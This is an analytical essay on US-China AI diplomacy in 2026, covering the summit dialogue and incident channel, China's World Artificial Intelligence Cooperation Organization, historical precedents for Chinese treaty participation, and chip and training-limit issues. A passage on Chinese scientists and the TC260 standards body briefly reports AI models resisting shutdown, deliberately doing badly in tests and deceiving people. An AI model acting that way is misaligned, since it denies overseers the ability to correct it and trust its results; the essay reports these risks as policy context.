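Xi was in the US from 23 to 25 September. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet that contained one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of results the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is seventh of the eight items.

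The table shows the Chinese and American texts side by side. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the American wording.

| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI | The same, related to SI |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
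| Second result | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | The same, for SI incidents |
| What to call the technology | No agreement mentioned | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" |

The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so both governments are apparently referring to the same dialogue. The Chinese ministry left out the agreement on terminology and kept writing "AI". The difference in terms is harmless while the two sides only exchange views, but it could cause trouble in a treaty. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a country could claim that a limit on superintelligence did not apply to any of its models.

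The incident channel is the more practical result, but it is vague. Stan reports that at the pre-summit talks the US had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The fact sheet did not define an incident, however. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

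The case for such a channel is that a government may mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company's network in the other, officials would have little time to decide whether anybody had ordered it. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building from there. Governments have the authority to handle a crisis, but companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier models, so a hotline between two ministries would not help much if neither could reach the engineers.

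The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the AI dialogue with Washington and stressed the UN's central role in a fair system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports.

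### What happened in November

Beijing had not published an agenda for the dialogue before the September summit, and Xiao thought this let the US shape the discussion. Afterwards some Chinese ideas appeared in a less official place. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said a person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told it that September had been too rushed for specifics, which would have to wait until November. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* it proposed three subjects:

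- common categories and grades of AI risk, beginning with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines, what information to share and what to do when a country fails to report;
- full Chinese participation in discussions of AI, with more countries heard.

The second goes well beyond anything in the summit texts, because silence would have some consequence. An idea in a state-linked account may not be one the government has adopted, so this is at most a hint of Beijing's position.

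On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting between the presidents would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had held a call with Vice Premier He Lifeng four days earlier. Xinhua's account of that call, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI. During the call, the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions.

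On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid this kind of step just before a dialogue.

Trump and Xi did discuss AI on 19 November, but they came away with three rather different descriptions of the result.

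Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent made the strongest claim, that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions human control only in general terms. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's claim, the agreement would extend the 2024 nuclear understanding to other weapons.

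It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a session. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue on 24 November only as set for that month. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may be counting the presidents' conversation as the exchange. They have published no agreed definition of an incident, no testing methods and no details of the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

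### Equal seats and soft texts

China took part as an equal in all five texts it signed, and none of them binds it. But it also took part as an equal in three of the meetings whose texts it declined, and those texts did not bind it either. Equal status and non-binding terms were therefore not enough to secure its signature, and the subject seems to have mattered too. China signed broad statements about risk, development and human control, but held back when drafts became more specific about military practice or thresholds for dangerous models. It behaved similarly in the test ban talks, where it accepted the principle but fought over what could trigger an inspection.

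The link between China's caution and who wrote the text is far from perfect. The US has behaved much the same way since 2025, refusing to endorse the Paris statement and the A Coruña document, so some of China's caution may be typical of great powers, whoever wrote the text.

China has not accepted any binding international duty on AI that others wrote, but it has had almost no chance to. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024. European governments negotiated it with eleven outside states, including the US, Japan and Canada. China was not one of them, and a country that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, with the consent of every existing party. China's absence from the treaty is therefore not a refusal to join, and neither was its absence from the space station.

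An allied consortium would ask China for much more than any of these forums has. It would set a specific, binding ceiling on training runs and require inspections. China has avoided even voluntary texts that took small steps toward such commitments. But none of those texts offered frontier chips or a share of the profits, and China's record at the WTO suggests that a large enough reward can change its answer.

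Washington might also never make the offer. Abiri thinks the obvious next subject for the two governments is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, but that an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. A US government that will not let a dialogue move towards global governance is unlikely to found a body that licenses training runs, whether or not China would be a member.

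## China's own AI proposals and the organization in Shanghai

Washington has never offered China a place in a joint AI body, but Beijing has set out its terms for one in a 2023 initiative, a 2024 UN resolution, a 2025 action plan and a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping. That same month, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The texts leave some room for unequal votes, but almost none for a body that a few governments set up by themselves and then open to China on conditions. WAICO gives China an organisation to lead, but it cannot supply advanced chips, which China would probably want most from an allied consortium.

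### The terms Beijing asks for

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its central demand is that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and it condemns technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, by which Beijing plainly means American export controls. It also supports talks "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", a line included in MIRI's collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

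The words "social system" rule out a political test for entry. Amodei's coalition would fail on that point alone, because it would ask members to reject AI-powered repression. MacAskill's project would invite every country and set no such condition.

The initiative is less clear about voting. It asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and a charter can apply the same voting rule to every member and still give richer members more votes. But an equal right to develop AI is hard to reconcile with a training ceiling that the US alone could lower.

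Beijing took some of this language to the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. It passed without a vote, with American support and more than 140 co-sponsors. Less than four months earlier, China had co-sponsored the American resolution on safe AI. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing can cite against chip controls, but it covers only civilian AI and binds nobody. Each government has backed the other's text when doing so required no concessions.

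Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own plan, which called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the principles in the Chinese plan: benefiting people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The Chinese plan's thirteen points include a call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Neither this plan nor China's 2023 initiative proposes a limit on training runs or foreign inspection of data centres, so the equal duties Beijing has in mind are light.

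In his speech of 17 July 2026, Xi spoke more strongly about both danger and fairness. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". He opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and said closer partnerships could prevent "historical injustice in AI", a phrase that connects AI to China's old grievance about the treaties. According to MIRI, he also urged governments to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" and called for "a consensus-based global governance framework".

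Of these phrases, "consensus" comes closest to a voting rule. If Xi meant it literally, China could block decisions, as it can at the WTO, and MacAskill's nine founders could not outvote it.

Beijing doesn't live up to all of this itself. It kept a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and it has restricted exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, while condemning others for disrupting supply chains. So these texts are better evidence of China's opening position than of its final one. China is least likely to compromise on the demand about social systems, because that demand protects the Communist Party's rule at home. At the WTO, China accepted far-reaching extra obligations on its economy, but it was very slow to change its censorship.

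### WAICO since the signing

Li proposed WAICO on the day he presented the action plan. In 2023 Beijing had wanted the UN to discuss a new institution, but now it was founding one outside the UN. The proposal came only twenty days after the leaders of the BRICS countries, including China, had rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and said the UN should remain at its centre, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. The UN was also making its own arrangements for AI governance. It has since appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, and its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026.

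The UN's leadership did not publicly treat WAICO as a rival. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) for China on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) puts the number of countries at 29 and describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an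 association of post-Soviet communications authorities. None of these functions would require China to limit its own AI development or disclose it to others.

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Asian signatories included Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Georgia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Dominica.

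In November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than 29 plus eight. Either the first 29 did not include China or another country signed without much publicity.

The US and the leading AI countries of Western Europe are not members. Japan, South Korea and India also seem to be absent, since reports of the signings do not mention them and any of the three joining would have been big news. None of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan is among the named signatories, though seven of them joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank despite American objections. The bank offered them a small share in something useful, whereas a forum for training and standards offers much less to a country with a strong AI industry.

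The agreement is very probably not in force. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, making China the first of the 38 founders to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). An agreement among 38 countries would not normally take effect with a single approval. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the approval showed China's commitment to the preparations and that China would push to get the organisation running, the business outlet Yicai reported.

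WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. The Council can also admit observers. The foreign ministry's announcement of the signing gives no voting formula, budget or conditions for leaving, and Guo did not provide them in November. They may be in the agreement itself, which the law professor Magliveras (2026) cites by article.

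WAICO's voting rule also affects how credibly China can object to an American majority in an allied consortium. With one vote per member, China would hold less than 3% of the Council's votes and would have to lead through its money, staff and position as host. It could then fairly say that it had accepted in Shanghai the equality it asked for elsewhere. If votes depend on contributions, China could easily end up with a veto, as it did in the bank, and its objections would be much less convincing.

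### Fifteen instruments compared

Guey and colleagues tried to measure how much WAICO differs from existing international AI instruments and institutions. They chose fifteen, ranging from the EU's AI Act to a BRICS statement, and coded each from a public document. The variables included who may join and how much formal structure a body has. A body's structure score was one point each for a published charter, a permanent staff, its own funding, a voting procedure and a settled list of members.

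For aims, they scored how strongly each text emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index therefore ranges from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. A text with full marks for the first three principles and half marks for the other two scores +2. The table shows seven of the fifteen.

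| Instrument or body | Who may enter | Breadth of membership, 0 to 1 | Orientation | Machinery, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit and declaration | A club | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
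| US-led network of safety institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | A region | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

WAICO and the safety institute network differ widely on both measures. The network has the narrowest membership of all fifteen bodies. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership, no test of values and an agenda focused on development. They call this the start of a second pole in AI governance.

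The gap that WAICO is supposed to fill looks smaller in Guey and colleagues' own table. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state, gets the top score for closing the divide between rich and poor countries, and falls on the development side of the index. Its score is half a point from that of China's 2023 initiative, a difference of one step on one principle. Guey and colleagues place UNESCO near the centre because it pairs development with human rights. That is reasonable, but another coder could put UNESCO in the same corner as China.

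The index is also a poor guide to whether China would accept safety rules, because it subtracts safety from everything else. A text that stressed all five principles would score +1, the same as one that stressed only development. China's action plan includes safety and controllability among its principles, so a high positive score doesn't mean Beijing is indifferent to safety.

Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. They acknowledge that they had not formally tested whether separate coders would give the same scores. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they scored WAICO on what Chinese officials said it would be. They had to judge several of its competitors on negotiated legal texts, which are usually narrower than a founding speech. WAICO now has an agreement, a Secretariat and a list of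 members, so it would get more than one point for machinery.

Guey and colleagues published testable predictions about the organization's membership. They expected members to come mostly from developing countries, which has happened. They expected no political condition for entry, and a membership that includes Brazil, Iran, Serbia and Vietnam suggests there is none, or none that anyone applies. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a Western-led group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Most of the known signatories are outside that group, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both and evidently did not think they had to choose.

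### Why Beijing founded it

Xi says WAICO answers the call of the Global South, meaning the world's poorer countries. Yao and the Fudan team support this by arguing that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, so developing countries risk continuing to supply data, buy others' products and follow others' rules. Researchers at Tsinghua made a similar case for WAICO in the Tsinghua CISS podcast *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). The need is real enough, since Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded instruments they coded makes closing the divide a central aim.

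China's promises so far are modest. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If China shared them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year. He also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather. The tool could save lives, but sharing it doesn't require a new international organisation.

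Helping poorer countries also helps Chinese companies. Yao describes a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and presents this as an example of a country gaining control over its own AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats the same process as a commercial threat. It argues that as Beijing's approach to AI rules and standards spreads, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models while American companies face higher costs. It was written two months before the signing and discusses Chinese proposals in general, but work on common standards is the part of WAICO's job that could have this effect. Chinese open models were already spreading without WAICO because they are cheap and good.

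George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition. WAICO probably didn't begin as a response, since Li proposed it in July 2025 and Washington launched Pax Silica that December, but Pax Silica may have made Beijing hurry. Xi promoted WAICO at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). However, WAICO has no chips or minerals to distribute, so it can't serve the same purpose as Pax Silica.

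Beijing might instead be keeping WAICO to trade away later for chips or a better place in an allied body. This idea seems to have no prominent advocate.

The Shanghai organization is probably not a bargaining chip. China would struggle to trade away a treaty that 37 other governments had signed, and it kept the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and its veto there, after Congress passed the IMF reform.

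Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, takes WAICO's wider purpose more seriously. He sees Chinese AI diplomacy moving on from infrastructure and technical standards to an attempt to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. Guey and colleagues do not predict what WAICO will achieve, but they think its design best fits "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and then take it to larger forums. The caucus explanation is the most convincing, and it is compatible with both the help for poorer countries and the commercial motive.

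Even if WAICO lasts, it would not make China much better off outside an allied consortium. If China refused a junior seat, it would fall back on its own companies, chips and engineers, and a secretariat in Shanghai does little to improve those. The organisation's effect is more political. Xi has told dozens of governments that no country should dominate AI, and he would find it embarrassing to then accept a junior place in a US-led project. Johnston's work on arms control suggests that Beijing cares how developing countries see it.

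WAICO could also help China inside such a project. If the reserve for countries in good standing carries votes under MacAskill's plan, China would want those countries to help it block major decisions. WAICO already meets in Shanghai and would be the obvious caucus for coordinating their votes.

### Scientists who fear a catastrophe

Some prominent Chinese scientists are as worried about advanced AI as anyone in the West. MIRI began a list of statements by these scientists and by officials in April 2026 and updated it that October. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. At an event with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody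 had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, complained at the same event that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In March 2024 he and other Chinese scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement on red lines for AI. The signatories asked governments to register training runs above a set size, and said no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Registration is a first step towards the monitoring that MacAskill's project would need, although each government would track its own companies under the scientists' proposal.

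Their concerns have reached official documents. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, warned that AI was trending towards "recursive self-improvement" and might exceed human control. It listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models, and discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly in tests. Xi's remarks about loss of control came two months earlier, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned at Davos in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries".

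It is hard to tell how much of this the scientists caused. Several of them help lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, which gives them access to officials but no new powers over companies. The government may also find their warnings useful because they make China look responsible abroad. MIRI chose its examples to show that China is willing to cooperate. Its researchers wrote the proposal for a treaty led jointly by the US and China, which depends on China's willingness to take part, and the list omits Chinese officials and executives who mainly want to catch up with the US. A Chinese law requiring approval for the largest training runs would be much better evidence of the scientists' influence than another speech.

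Even with more influence, the scientists might not make Beijing more willing to accept junior membership. Nobody quoted in MIRI's list of statements asks for it. Ding wanted rules that all countries would discuss, with the UN at the core, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has argued that the US and China should build trust and deal with existential risks together. If China's leaders shared Zeng's fears, they would have more reason to accept a training ceiling that bound everybody, but also more reason to fear a project in which the US and its allies alone decided when to train above it.

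## What decided each case, and how AI compares

What China has joined and refused since the 1970s is better evidence of what it would accept than its speeches on AI, which describe the kind of body it would like to join. The table compares ten of those cases. It leaves out the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and WAICO, which China founded, and the AI summits, whose texts are not binding.

| Case | What China could get only inside | Outside option | Did inferior terms expire? | Standing once in | Checks on China | Was China invited? |
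|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, joined 2001 | Secure access to markets | Poor | Some did | Equal vote | Frequent reviews, binding rulings | It applied, then bargained for 15 years |
| IMF and World Bank, joined 1980 | Loans, expertise, Taiwan's seat | Poor | No, but its vote grew | Small vote | Light | It took over a seat |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined 1992 | Legal standing as a nuclear power | Good, but lonely | It had none | Top class, with a veto | Voluntary | Open to it from the start |
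| Test ban, signed 1996 | Credit with other countries | Good: keep testing | It had none | Equal | Monitoring stations, inspections by majority vote | It helped write the text |
| Missile export group, applied 2004 | Possible shelter from US sanctions | Fair | None on offer | Would have been equal | None | Members did not agree to admit it |
| Three-way nuclear talks, still refusing | Limits on US and Russian weapons | Good: keep building | None on offer | Equal party | Probably intrusive | Yes |
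| Intelsat, joined 1977 | A vote and a return on investment | Fair: it already used the satellites | No, but votes followed use | Tiny vote | None | Open to it |
| Galileo, joined 2003 | Contracts and know-how | Fair: BeiDou was under way | No, they got worse | Partner without the encrypted service | None | Yes |
| ITER, joined 2006 | Results of a shared reactor | Fair | It had none | Equal to the US | None on its own reactors | Yes, in time to negotiate |
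| Space station, never joined | Work aboard the station | Weak at first, later good | No terms offered | None | None | No |

China accepted inferior terms in the WTO, the IMF and World Bank, Intelsat, and Galileo. Each time it got something it could not easily get elsewhere, and it never had to give up a strategic technology of its own. The test ban did require China to stop nuclear testing, but the US had to stop too. So China has accepted unequal terms and a duty to stop strategic work, but never both in one agreement. MacAskill's project would combine them, because China would have to stop frontier training while American companies could continue it inside the project.

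There is little evidence on whether expiry dates matter, because only the WTO gave China inferior terms with fixed end dates, and Beijing might have signed without them. The missile group and the space station are little guide to what China would accept, because other governments made the decision. Ten cases are also too few to conclude much from how many went each way, especially since they span fifty years in which China went from poverty to being the world's second-largest economy.

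### Outside options and how much others need China

The political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector argue that China's approach to an international regime depends on how good its outside option is and on whether the regime can work without China. When the outside option is poor, China invests in the regime. When the option is good and others can manage without China, it lets them do the work. When the option is good and others need China, it threatens to withhold support until it wins concessions. Their article applies this to North Korea's nuclear programme and financial regulation, and their book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), also covers Central Asia and climate talks.

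The three-way nuclear talks fit the theory closely. China can keep building warheads, Washington can't get a three-way limit without China, and Beijing has held out for deep American and Russian cuts. The WTO case also fits. China's alternative to joining was a vote in Congress every year, and China accepted many conditions to escape that.

The test ban treaty fits the theory badly. China could have kept testing, and the treaty cannot take effect without China, so China should have demanded a lot in return for signing, but there is little sign that it got anything. China has never ratified the treaty, so it may still be holding out, but that explanation is less convincing because the US has not ratified the treaty either.

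### Status

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) explains Chinese and Russian foreign policy since the Cold War mainly by the two countries' wish to be great powers again. It draws on social identity theory, a psychological theory about how people draw self-respect from the groups they belong to. A group that feels looked down on can imitate the groups above it, compete with them, or seek respect in another field where it can do well. On this reading, joining the WTO was imitation, and WAICO is an attempt to lead in a field where the US has shown little interest.

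The theory explains the test ban well, since Beijing cared what other countries thought of it, but it explains the three-way nuclear talks much less well. Washington was inviting China to join the US and Russia as one of the three leading nuclear powers, and few invitations carry more prestige. *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko on the same research, recommends summits and strategic dialogues because they symbolise that states are political equals. China declined the three-way talks because they would probably have left it with fewer weapons.

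Status can also explain opposite outcomes, because China's decision to join a club on harsh terms can be attributed to the prestige of membership and a refusal to the humiliation of the terms. The brief predicts that China is more likely to let its currency rise out of self-interest than in response to "humiliating demands" from Congress or the IMF, yet China signed a WTO protocol full of clauses that singled it out.

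Larson and Shevchenko predicted in 2010 that a "Concert of Democracies" with ideological conditions for entry would defeat itself, because China and Russia would withdraw cooperation or act as spoilers. China's record is milder. It kept its missile export rules after the missile group turned it down, and it built its own space station. An allied AI consortium such as Amodei's should probably expect a rival project from Beijing more than sabotage.

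The two theories explain more together than either does alone. How much China demands seems to depend on its alternatives, while status affects the form of the concessions it wants. Neither theory does much to explain when Washington would want China to join, which may matter more for AI than anything Beijing decides.

### The balance in late 2026

When China joined the WTO in 2001, its economy was about an eighth the size of America's at market exchange rates, compared with about two-thirds now. The next table applies the same six questions to MacAskill's project. It includes the WTO for comparison because that is the clearest case of China accepting harsh terms.

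| | The WTO in 2001 | MacAskill's AI project in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world output | About 4% | 16.7% |
| What China could get only inside | Secure access to markets | The right to buy frontier chips, and some votes |
| Outside option | Poor | Models a few months behind, and a shortage of good chips |
| Do the inferior terms expire? | Some, on fixed dates | Within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest |
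| Standing once in | Equal vote | Minority vote without a veto |
| Checks on China | Reviews and rulings on trade | Oversight of large training runs |
| Was China invited? | After long bargaining | Only in a draft |

How far China trails the United States in AI depends heavily on the measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A small difference in scores can still take months to close. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in time and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. All these figures come from released models, so they exclude anything the companies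 have kept private.

The gap may now be growing. Chinese companies have relied partly on *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing this much harder in September. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the gap, then about three to six months, could reach nine if distillation became impossible, according to a report in The Information summarised in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). Z.ai has already missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that learns from American models can follow them quite closely, but it depends on access to them and will find it hard to overtake them.

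Chips are China's larger weakness. Parekh cites a figure that Nvidia's chips will deliver more than 25 times as much AI computing this year as Huawei's. This exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei mostly in China, but it shows how little of Nvidia's output Huawei can yet replace. Chinese chips also tend to run on different software systems from one another, so developers spend time adapting their models to each one, as a former head of a Chinese government research academy told China Daily.

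For a while Chinese companies got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires data centres to have a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. Existing data centres have 90 days to comply. Moonshot, which trained its Kimi K3 model largely on chips outside China, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to all of those chips.

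Beijing probably wouldn't accept just any terms for the right to buy frontier chips. It has itself been blocking imports from Nvidia and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, according to New York Times reporting that Parekh relays. It apparently sees dependence on American chips as a danger in itself, and a supply that the founders of an AI project could cut off by a vote would not remove that danger. US restrictions also give China another reason to speed up its own chipmaking, as experts told AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), and China already has some progress to build on. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes how Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace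 where developers pay for access to models.

Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. They are also cheap. In the 30 days to 7 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, with about 85 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. OpenRouter's customers can switch models and shop on price, so its rankings overstate how widely cheap models are used. Still, an allied project that offered other countries paid access to its models would compete with good models that cost much less.

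Kastner and colleagues' theory predicts fairly clearly that Beijing will hold out for better terms, because China's outside option is decent and the allied monopoly cannot work without its restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the gap grows well beyond six months, the allies will need China less and China will have more reason to accept poor terms. Some people in Washington may therefore prefer to wait, but waiting also makes it harder for China to trust what Washington offers.

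### Stopping training and opening data centres

When China cut its tariffs, its companies lost some sales at home but could keep making the same products, and several became very good at it. A company that stops frontier training stops learning how to do it, and its best researchers may leave. As AI does more of the research on the next generation of AI, companies that keep training get further ahead and also improve faster. If a deal collapses, a government can raise tariffs again within weeks, but it cannot make up two years of missed research that quickly.

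Zhu also had his own reasons to open China's markets, since foreign competition would force state companies to change. It is less clear that anyone in Beijing wants a foreign limit on training. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) has the best evidence that they might not mind one. It reports that a Chinese AI expert said at a meeting in Tokyo that there was some interest in AGI in China, but it was not driving Communist Party policy. Chinese companies were more interested in robots and other products that make money soon. If that is right, Beijing would lose less than Washington by giving up frontier training. But this is one unnamed expert's view, and a request to renounce AGI could make leaders who don't care about it now start to care.

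A training limit is also much harder to fix in a treaty than a tariff, because computing power is only one ingredient of a capable model. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, which is a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. MacAskill's ceiling is 10²⁷ operations. On this trend, a company five years from now could match a model trained at that ceiling with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what DeepSeek used for R1, the model that made it famous in early 2025. To keep the same ability out of reach, the project would have to lower its ceiling to that level. China could agree to a generous limit and then find that a responsible manager had to cut it by more than 99%.

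China's compliance would be harder to check in AI than in trade. A tariff is public, and trade partners can see from their own sales whether China is applying it, but nobody can see from outside what a data centre is computing. MIRI's draft would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips until the chips can reliably report their own use. Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would also interview researchers.

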